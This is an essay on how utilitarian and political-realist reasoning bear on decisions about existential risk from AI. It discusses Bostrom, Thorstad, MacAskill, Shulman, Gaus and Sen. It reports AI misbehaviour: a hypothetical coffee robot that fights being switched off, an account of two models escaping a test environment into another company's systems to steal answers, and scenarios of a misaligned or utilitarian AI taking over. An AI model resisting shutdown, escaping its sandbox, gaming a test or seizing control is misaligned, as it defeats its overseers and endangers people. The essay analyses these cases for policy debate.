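# Political realism and utilitarian reasoning in deciding how to act on existential risk from AI

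## Two ways of deciding what to do about AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war is often considered one, and over the past two decades a growing number of researchers have come to see advanced artificial intelligence as another. People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about how to decide. Some look for the action that most improves a single overall quantity, such as humanity's chance of survival or the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. This approach comes mostly from utilitarian moral philosophy. Others start with who holds power, what those people could agree on, and which concrete step is possible now. Their approach is closer to political realism, the theory that politics has its own standards, such as order and legitimacy,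 and is not applied morality. Legitimacy here means that the people subject to a decision accept that whoever made it was entitled to make it.

### Why some researchers fear AI

The worry begins with the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, illustrates it in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot runs over the cat on its way to the coffee machine and fights anyone who reaches for its off switch. It resists because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off, not because it has a will to live. Nobody yet knows how to reliably align systems much cleverer than people, and such systems may arrive quickly if AI takes over the work of designing its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. A badly aligned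 system that could outplan every human institution would have the same reason to resist being switched off, and far better means of doing so. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), Leahy asked who would win if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources.

People at the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, now say much the same in public. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger in September 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two colleagues who stayed backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team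 there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that isn't based on a record of past cases, but it is not an unusual one. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

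The coffee robot has a small real-life counterpart. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without outside help. The episode is good evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal by means nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of them.

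### The debate between Leahy and Bach

In June 2023 Leahy debated the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), Leahy starts from particular people. "I don't want my mom to die," he said, then named himself, the host and Bach. He cared about his friends and family having a good time, not about the unfolding of thermodynamic processes. He argued that humanity ends in ruin by default, as any intelligent species does if it cannot coordinate, but that people could still build a beneficial AGI with enough time and effort. He thought regulation was difficult but worth exploring.

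Bach considered the same prospect on a much longer timescale. He called AGI one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science, and he considered global control of it unrealistic. He explained both views a few months later in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a three-hour interview with Michaël Trazzi. He imagined a bacterium intelligent enough to foresee photosynthesis. It might well want to delay photosynthesis for a few billion years because so many of its kind would be displaced, but without photosynthesis there would be no animals or people. He argued that machine minds could be a step of that size. Bach would therefore align AI with what he calls the longest game, which is roughly the conduct of whatever agent could keep acting furthest into the future. He considers humans too short-lived and selfish to serve as the standard.

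Bach's doubts about regulation are practical. He pointed out that states with nuclear weapons kept others from getting them, but that no contract among the leading powers would have prevented the weapons from being developed, and that a power that forgoes AGI may face a rival that does not. He accepts regulation where it can be enforced. Drivers pay through their taxes for police who fine them for speeding, and on average everyone arrives sooner, but nobody polices all the world's AI developers in that way. He also expected that rules made under present incentives would block useful AI and miss the dangerous kind, whereas the internet laws that work were responses to problems that had already occurred.

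This last comparison is the weak point of his case. Societies learn from car crashes and internet fraud because most people survive them. Bach can justify waiting for specific harms only because he thinks AGI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, which Leahy disputes.

Bach also objected to Leahy's starting point, which is that he does not want his mother to die. Bach argued that this preference cannot be the basis of a morality, just as a thief cannot justify stealing by saying that he likes chocolate. If people have only preferences, he thought, they are left with conflict and negotiation. Trazzi read Leahy more kindly: if a moral theory ends in sacrificing his mother, Leahy rejects the theory. On that reading, the preference guards against galaxy-brained reasoning, in which an elaborate argument leads to a conclusion that plain judgement rejects. Bach's complaint would not much trouble a political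 realist, who sees politics as mostly conflict and negotiation.

Neither Bach nor Leahy fits neatly as a utilitarian or a political realist. Bach has an aim on the scale of the universe and a hard-headed view of what states will do. Leahy wants something more simple and familiar, but achieving it would require much more of politics.

### Counting consequences

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their consequences. Consequentialists can disagree about which consequences matter, and one might value knowledge, equality or the survival of a culture, each for its own sake. Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made famous in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, is the form of consequentialism that counts total welfare and gives everyone's welfare equal weight. A stranger's mother counts for as much as one's own, and on the usual reading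 so does a person born a million years from now. This is why utilitarians who think about extinction tend to find it so important.

Since nobody knows the consequences in advance, utilitarians usually compare actions by expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Trazzi came close to this calculation when he answered the story about the bacteria. He did not think the bacteria would press the button for photosynthesis if it had a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of killing everyone.

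Whether they should press depends on how valuable the new world would be. Suppose life as it is has a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and the transformed world a value of V. Pressing then has an expected value of 0.1 × V + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1V, which is better than refusing if V is greater than 10. For someone who thinks as Leahy does, hardly any V is large enough, because pressing has a 90% chance of killing his family, but someone who adds up welfare over billions of years could easily put V above 10.

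This reasoning need not favour recklessness, because the bacteria could also wait and study the button. If study raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%, waiting would be worth 0.5V minus the value lost through delay. When V is enormous and the delay is short, waiting is much better than pressing the button now. Most utilitarian writing on existential risk uses similar reasoning to argue for caution. But the result depends on the numbers used, and above all on the choice of maximand, the single quantity that a person or movement tries to make as large as possible.

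### Rochau and Weber

The other tradition, political realism, owes a good deal to the defeat of German liberals in the revolutions of 1848. The liberals had a constitution, a parliament and, as they saw it, the better arguments, but they lost to kings who had kept their armies. Ludwig von Rochau, a liberal who had spent years in exile after joining a failed uprising in Frankfurt in 1833, tried to explain why in *Grundsätze der Realpolitik* (*Principles of Realpolitik*, 1853). He thought liberals had confused being right with being strong, and that anyone who wants to change a state has to study the forces at work in it.

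Realpolitik in this sense means choosing political action based on the forces actually at work, not on ideals alone. The word later became associated with Bismarck and came to suggest a cynicism that Rochau had not intended. He still wanted German unity and constitutional government. He also counted ideas among the forces, because he thought a belief's political importance depends on how many people hold it and how firmly, whether or not it is true. By Rochau's standard, a campaigner who spends a year changing public opinion about AI is practising realpolitik as much as one who spends it lobbying ministers.

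The German sociologist Max Weber gave the problem its best-known form in "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, during the German revolution. He contrasted an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what principle demands and leaves the results to God or the world. Weber's example was a revolutionary syndicalist, who wants to overthrow capitalism through the unions. The syndicalist sees his task as keeping the flame of protest alive, and he won't change his mind even if someone proves to him that his strike will cause a political backlash and deepen the oppression of his own class. If things go badly, he blames other people's stupidity.

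A politician who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of what he does, including those that come about through other people's weakness, because he has no right to assume that people are good. Weber added that good ends often require morally dubious means, and that no ethical theory can determine when the end justifies them. But he thought the two ethics complete each other, and that a person with a real calling for politics needs both. Near the close of the lecture, he said he was deeply moved by a mature person who feels the full weight of the consequences and at some point still says, as Luther did, that he can do no other.

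Weber's politician and the utilitarian both take consequences into account, and both would object to the syndicalist's disregard for them. They disagree about how to count consequences. Weber did not believe that peace, justice and national survival could be added up on a common scale, and his politician answers only for what he can foresee, which is much less than the whole future.

A utilitarian can take politics into account without compromising their principles. In a made-up example, a worldwide treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and has a 1% chance of adoption, while a national testing law would cut it by 1 point and has a 50% chance. The expected reduction is 0.1 points for the treaty and 0.5 for the law. Feasibility, or how likely an outcome is if the people concerned try to bring it about, is one of the factors being multiplied, so a utilitarian who ignores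 it is misapplying utilitarianism.

### What to aim at and how to choose

The dispute between utilitarians and political realists over AI risk involves two questions that are usually treated as one. The first is whether to aim at one quantity or at several goods that do not reduce to each other. The second is whether to choose actions by a calculation over the whole future or by looking for the next achievable step. An answer to one question does not commit anybody to an answer to the other. For example, someone who shows that welfare cannot be summed has not shown that planning for the far future is foolish. Each of the four combinations of answers has defenders, or people who come close to defending it.

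In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined maximising a single quantity with considering the whole future. He argued that so many people could live in the future that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else. He drew from this a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Bach comes close to this position without adopting it. He has written that playing the longest game "maximizes agency in the universe", which sounds like maximising a single quantity over the longest possible horizon. Yet he told The Inside View that utilitarianism fails, after remarking how hard it is to understand the consequences of our actions. He would not give a number when asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI.

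Toby Ord, another philosopher, considers the same immense future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century and compares this with his estimates for other dangers. He argues for acting partly for the sake of future welfare, but also because people owe something to the generations who built civilisation and because it is reckless for a species to gamble with everything it has. A reader who rejects utilitarianism can therefore accept most of the book.

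A single aim with a modest next step is harder to find in a pure form. The staff of AI companies who signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 come near it. They single out the danger of AI that designs its successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked for little, given how grave some of them think this danger is. Nolan recounts that the more than 1,200 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause itself. The signatories no doubt care about other things too, but someone who cared only about the odds of survival could have signed for that reason alone.

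Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, pursues several goods and proceeds step by step. In 2025 his company backed laws in California and New York that require AI developers to be open about risks. By June 2026 he thought the dangers clear enough to justify binding rules, and he proposed technical testing of frontier models, modelled on the way the US regulator certifies aircraft. He left room for stricter measures if AI becomes more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposals that month also included wage insurance, tax incentives and a wider social safety net, which do little about extinction but address a different worry, that AI will disrupt people's livelihoods. Amodei did not try to measure the two worries in a single unit. He also runs a company that would have to follow the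 rules he proposes, the kind of fact Rochau would have wanted considered.

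## Maximising one quantity

The best-known argument for a single aim is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and at first it seems to favour haste. Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, if an advanced civilisation settled it. With about 10¹³ stars and ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it therefore means that more than ten trillion potential lives are never lived. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom attached little weight to the exact figures, since all of them are enormous.

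A utilitarian who stopped there would try to speed up technology by any means available. Bostrom then compared the cost of arriving late with the cost of never arriving. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A ten-million-year delay then loses 1% of the value, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of risk that humanity never reaches that future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

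Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". This conclusion assumes that a future person's welfare counts as much as a present person's, and that the future has room for a vast number of people whose lives are worth living. It also assumes that people now can change the chance that this future comes about, and that they compare their options by expected value. Welfare need not mean pleasure. Bostrom thought that someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty would reach the same conclusion, provided that a good life doesn't count for less because many others are living one or because it comes later.

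In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom repeated the argument with much smaller numbers. If humanity never leaves Earth and a billion people live here at any time for another billion years, there would still be 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. He proposed maxipok as a rule for anyone acting out of impartial concern for others, and counted any outcome without an existential catastrophe as acceptable. People can apply the rule without estimating the welfare of everyone who might live, which saves a great deal of calculation.

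### Surviving more than one century

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that total welfare is what matters, but doubts that people alive now can affect it as much as Bostrom's multiplication suggests. A one-in-a-hundred-million cut in risk saves a hundred million lives only if it raises the chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years. Humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century, so if that risk is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, and to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century. Ord puts the existential risk in the present century at about one in six. The cut that looks tiny in Bostrom's calculation would therefore require people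 to reduce the risk per century by a factor of almost a hundred thousand, and to keep it that low for a billion years.

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and a billion people live in each century that humanity survives. The expected future is only four centuries long. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% adds five years, which for a billion people comes to fifty million lives of a hundred years. Bostrom's method gives 10¹⁴ lives for the same percentage point, two million times as many. Fifty million lives are still a very good reason to act, but they no longer outweigh everything else a person might do.

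Thorstad's own example is a pandemic programme. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. On the most favourable of their models, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad then assumed a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and that the programme reduces risk only in the present century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, well above the $100 or so at which good global health charities can save a year of life. With a total risk of only 1% per century, the cost was between $13 and $50, and biosecurity again looked more cost-effective than the charities.

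This is a problem for the people who are most frightened, because the more dangerous they think the coming centuries will be, the less there is to gain from surviving this one. They usually respond by assuming that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point, as in the example above, would add about ten thousand expected centuries of human life instead of a twentieth of one. People who work on AI have a reason to believe something like this, since a well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from later dangers. But the argument then depends mostly on a forecast about millions of years.

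Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), which mentions a possible future population of 10⁵². With a population that large, even a small chance that the time of perils is real makes the stakes astronomical again. This argument depends on multiplying a small probability by a vast value, which critics call fanaticism.

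### People who might never exist

Some philosophers reject the first premise and give no weight to people who might never exist. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad for the people it kills but does not harm the generations that would have followed, because they never exist.

Bostrom worked out what such a view implies for a utilitarian. Sudden extinction would take an average of about forty years from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this a huge disaster but roughly comparable to poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk would be one very important cause among others. At the probabilities that AI researchers give, it might well still be the top priority. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today.

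Bostrom then noticed that the view is less cautious than it sounds. If advanced technology could cure ageing, people alive now might live to enjoy the vast future themselves, but only if it arrives before they die. In a made-up example, building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, waiting ten years halves the risk, and success in either case ends death from disease and old age. Going ahead leads to 800 million expected deaths. Waiting leads to nearly a billion, because roughly 600 million people die in the meantime and everyone else then faces a 5% risk of extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore go ahead, while a total utilitarian, who also counts trillions of possible future people, should wait.

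Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the strict version of the view gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. This is a well-known difficulty, and most people find the implication hard to accept. It follows because any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so a century later the people alive will be different individuals, none of whom would otherwise have existed to be better or worse off. A milder version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, but a large enough number of other people can still outweigh them.

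### A safer future that is slightly worse

Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with the time and money they have, and many of them have taken up existential risk for Bostrom's reasons. William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, and Guive Assadi agree that the far future matters enormously but reject maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% worse at all later times. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the world government, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts. Forethought's *Against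 Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

They divide the value of any action into two parts. The first, existential impact, is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value the future would otherwise have. In the example this is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second, trajectory impact, is the new probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the change in the future's value. Here this is 1 × −5, a loss of 5, so the total is a loss of 4.

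Maxipok would be a reliable guide if existential impact were nearly always the larger part. That would be true if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that they might, because any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually find its way to the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Another defence is that value has an upper limit which any large, happy civilisation would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi answer that there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad suffering can be, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. Rival groups might also divide space among themselves and use their shares well or badly,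 which could leave the total value anywhere between the two extremes.

Their example depends on the 5% loss lasting as long as civilisation does. Few political arrangements have lasted even a thousand years, and if later generations could reform the world government, the loss would be tiny compared with extinction. MacAskill and Assadi think that AGI could make institutions and values permanent, as nothing has before. If so, someone who cares about the whole future has to ask who will control the first such systems, as well as whether anybody will survive them. A plan that gave one company or state control of AGI might then be the wrong choice even if it offered the best odds of survival.

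### Human survival or total welfare

The goal "reduce existential risk" also leaves open whose existence is at stake. Bostrom's 2003 definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not to humanity, and machines built on Earth could fit that description. If humans die out and happy machines spread through the galaxy, there may be no existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording. A permanent tyranny over ten billion people, however, would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had survived.

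The difference matters only if machines can have welfare. Nobody knows whether they can, but Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect that conscious machines would get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Owners could copy the machines in moments and run them thousands of times faster than a brain. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would be hard to justify giving it to the human in a shortage. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar being, the "utility monster", in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism.

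AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) describes the influence of utilitarianism in the AI industry as an "insider threat". Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but a utilitarian engineer believes that AIs with utilitarian values would govern better. Even without wanting humans to die, the engineer might release an AI capable of taking over and accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of far more welfare.

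The essay's evidence that such people have influence is uneven. AI Frontiers lists personal ties between effective altruism and Anthropic, including marriages and a house that Dario Amodei once shared with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations and now works at the company. These ties are evidence that effective altruists have influence there, but they don't show that any of them would trade human survival for happy machines, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none would. Adelstein's writing is more relevant. In a guest post for the research group Forethought, he argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection, which he considers much better than keeping humans in control. But he was a visiting scholar at a think tank when he wrote it and was not building AI.

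The only numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 10% of people who work in the field would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better, and that another 5% would accept it because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. The essay classes the 10% as utilitarians and the 5% as accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence or energy use rather than welfare.

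In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) was less definite, estimating that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. The motives he listed include selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity, romantic attachment to AI and the feeling that AIs are humanity's children. Utilitarianism isn't on the list, though what he calls "sacrificial transhumanism", the willingness to give up humanity for a transhuman future, could overlap with it. Even 1% would be alarming in an industry this powerful, but most of these developers would still be dangerous if they gave up utilitarianism.

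The AI Frontiers essay also relies on Shulman and Bostrom, whom it presents as philosophers comfortable with surrendering the future to AIs. It accurately quotes them as saying that total well-being would be much greater in a world of digital super-beneficiaries. The essay could have quoted a harsher sentence from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they write that, from a "simple utilitarian perspective", we ought to "let humanity perish" once super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful. But they go straight on to moral views that reject this conclusion. They also warn in their abstract that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity.

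Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium, but this comparison omits how large the share would be. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create so much wealth that 0.01% of it could be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, while total utilitarians would get 99.99% of what they want. They recommend the split as a hedge against moral error, as a way to respect different moral views and "simply as a matter of realpolitik".

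The essay is more convincing on what utilitarians would do if they couldn't have the compromise. Suppose that guaranteeing a place for humans meant accepting a 1% chance of losing the digital future altogether. A strict total utilitarian would refuse, because the human share adds at most 0.01% to the total, while the guarantee lowers the expected total by about 1%. The compromise therefore protects humans only while doing so reduces the total very little. Shulman and Bostrom recognise part of the problem, and say that the hard task is to find an arrangement that stops either side from trampling the other later.

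A utilitarian can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows whether any AI feels anything, and that if machines that felt nothing replaced humans, the universe would lose all its value with no one left to correct the mistake. An AI that escaped human control would also be unlikely to devote itself to happiness. MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value, even if it keeps some humans alive as people have kept giant pandas. For now, utilitarians and people who simply want humanity to survive have the same reasons to prevent a takeover. The utilitarian's reply would weaken if good evidence emerged that AIs were conscious and happy.

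AI Frontiers proposes that governments eventually block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, and that AIs follow Eigenism, which weights each person's welfare by how closely connected they are to whoever is deciding. Eigenism would let parents put their own children first, which nearly everyone thinks is permissible. But it may protect humanity less well than its supporters hope, because people may come to have closer ties with AI assistants and colleagues than with human strangers on the other side of the world. Shulman and Bostrom had already made this observation when they considered favouring members of one's own community.

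### Karnofsky's warning

Karnofsky, whom AI Frontiers later named among effective altruism's links to Anthropic, warned against maximising in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't really sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists aim to maximise the good, and he thought none of them really knew what that was. Some believe that the more people there are in the long-run future the better, while others believe something close to the opposite. If both camps maximised without restraint, they would be enemies.

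Karnofsky worried most about honesty. It is unclear whether utilitarianism tells people to keep a promise when breaking it would free them to do more good. Even if 80% of utilitarians concluded that they should keep it, the other 20% would be enough to make a community noticeably untrustworthy, and their conduct might persuade others that honesty was no longer worthwhile. He thought effective altruists had mostly avoided this because they were reasonable people with ordinary mixed values, not because their principles prevented it. Two months after he wrote this, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in a fraud.

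One objection is that a competent maximiser would keep promises because trust is useful. Karnofsky agreed that honesty probably serves most goals that effective altruists might choose, but he doubted that anyone could prove this convincingly enough to restrain everybody. He also pointed out that spreading a goal can hinder it, because a thousand people who each try to maximise welfare may produce less of it than a thousand who keep their word. And he thought honesty was good in itself.

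Ardenlk, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, replied that uncertainty about what is valuable already makes maximisers moderate, because it leads them to hedge their bets, try several approaches and avoid alienating others who might help them resolve it. Ardenlk compared this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI safer by leaving it unsure of its goals.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make a maximiser hedge. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that one cause is best and 40% confident that another is, with equal stakes either way. If every pound does as much good as the last, the donor maximises expected value by giving everything to the first cause. Hedging makes sense when returns diminish, when the donor can learn something by waiting, or when other people's cooperation is worth keeping. At least one of these is often true. The stakes are also rarely equal. Shulman and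 Bostrom note that, on some ways of handling moral uncertainty, a person should give all resources to super-beneficiaries even if they think this is unlikely to be the best use of those resources, because so much would be at stake if it were. They find it more plausible that at least some resources should go to existing humans.

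## Choosing among the steps that politics allows

Whatever people hope to maximise, they have to choose among steps that governments, companies and voters might actually take. A utilitarian can treat this as a problem of estimating probabilities. Political realists think politics also raises questions of its own, such as who is entitled to decide, and that no calculation of welfare can guide a society that hasn't settled them. Their case is easier to follow once it is clear what people mean when they call a proposal feasible.

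### Impossible or only unlikely

Someone who calls a proposal infeasible may mean that nobody could bring it about, or only that anyone who tried would probably fail. The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish these two claims in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Roughly, they call a state of affairs feasible if people could bring it about. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make some outcomes impossible. Soft constraints, such as an economic system or a religion, only make an outcome less likely, and people can sometimes loosen them.

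Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that hard constraints rule out few serious political proposals, because hardly any would break a law of nature. She prefers to ask how feasible a proposal is, and measures this by P(O | A), the probability of the outcome O given A, the best action open to whoever is trying to bring it about. A very good outcome may be worth pursuing even if this probability is low.

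The number also depends on who is trying. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave their country, but Australia can do little to take them in unless he does. Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness as a soft constraint but not the agent's own, since otherwise people could escape an obligation just by not wanting to meet it. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, finds the same contrast in American healthcare. A senator who wants a reform to pass need only vote for it, while volunteers with day jobs must first persuade voters and politicians, which leaves them less time for other causes.

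An international halt to frontier AI development is physically possible. It is more feasible for the US president than for a campaign group, though the president would still depend on the Chinese government and others. Feasibility also changes over time. A person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class. Similarly, a halt that nobody could verify today might become feasible once someone builds the means to verify it. The AI company staff who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow down, without asking for a slowdown, reasoned in much the same way.

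### Ranking options without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2008) argues that political philosophers spent too much effort describing a perfectly just society. He points out that people can compare a Picasso with a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture, and that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help them compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Eighteenth-century campaigners against slavery didn't first have to work out what to do about every other injustice.

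Sen also argued that one cannot rank societies by how far they fall short of the ideal, because they fall short in different ways. One society may restrict liberty while another distributes income unfairly, and a description of a society that does neither gives no way to weigh one failing against the other. Similarly, if one AI policy leaves a higher risk of extinction and another a higher risk of dictatorship, a description of a world with neither danger does not help in choosing between them.

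A utilitarian can accept most of this, since comparing the expected value of two policies doesn't require a description of the best possible world. Utilitarians disagree with Sen about whether every pair of options can be ranked. They assume it can, at least in principle. Sen thought some pairs would remain unranked even with full information, because some considerations conflict in ways nobody can resolve. He was content to act on the comparisons people can agree on.

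He admitted that a series of improvements need not end at the best option, or end at all. Suppose three parties share power. The first ranks a transparency law first, a testing law second and a halt third. The second ranks testing first, then the halt, then transparency. The third ranks the halt first, then transparency, then testing. Two of the three parties prefer transparency to testing, two prefer testing to a halt, and two prefer a halt to transparency. A coalition that always took the step a majority preferred would cycle through the three policies without settling on one.

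### Gaus's mountains

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus described another way improvements can go wrong, using an old comparison between the search for justice and mountain climbing. Height represents how just a society is, and horizontal distance represents how much its institutions differ from those of the ideal. On a single smooth hill, every step up is also a step towards the top. In a range with many peaks, a climber who only goes up will stop on a nearby peak, which may be low, and can reach a higher one only by going down first.

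Gaus (2018), replying to critics of the book, gives an example of a society that can leave each of four things (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. At present officials supply the public goods and the market does everything else. A market socialist scores this arrangement 50 for justice and gives 100 to an ideal in which people vote on everything except private goods. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to the ideal, but the score would drop to 40 because the market would still set incomes and the rich might dominate the voting. Letting officials set incomes would raise the score to 60, but the socialist counts that as a step away from the ideal.

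Gaus called this "The Choice". It arises because institutions affect one another. For example, the value of voting on public goods depends on how incomes are distributed. He took the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who modelled organisms as N genes that each interact with K others. The model can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents fitness. When K is zero, the effects of the genes add up and the landscape is one smooth hill. As K grows, the landscape becomes more rugged, and when K is at its maximum, changing a single gene can move the organism's fitness to any level.

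Gaus used the model mainly to argue against idealists. Social scientists know something about societies like the present one but very little about societies that differ from it in several ways at once, so the score of 100 is mostly a guess. People who give up a sure gain to pursue that society may find, as they get closer, that they no longer want it.

But his mountain comparison poses just as much of a problem for a realist who always takes the next available improvement. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, revolutionary communists fought the reforms that led to European social democracy. They knew the reforms would make life better, but feared that workers would then settle for too little. Someone who wants to halt AI development may have the same fear about a weak transparency law.

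How much people should worry about settling for small improvements depends partly on how long they think they have. A society that settles for a small improvement can usually try another route later. But if companies are only a few years from building systems that nobody can control, there may be no second attempt, and a minor law could use up public attention needed for stronger measures. The benefits of a worldwide halt are also uncertain, because nobody has much idea how it would work in practice, including who would enforce it and how it would end. Campaigners can often avoid Gaus's choice between improving things now and pursuing the ideal. For example, a law that makes companies disclose what their systems can do is an improvement now, and it also gives governments information they would need for a halt.

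### Parts of a good plan

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out a related problem, called the theory of second best. If one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is not generally the best remaining option. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. In an ideal economy, firms would compete and would not pollute. But if the government cannot stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

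Estlund (2014) gives a political version in *Utopophobia*. Perfectly impartial people might be better off without institutions that let victims of injustice claim compensation, since such institutions could encourage everyone to think selfishly. But doing without these institutions might be a disaster among people as they are.

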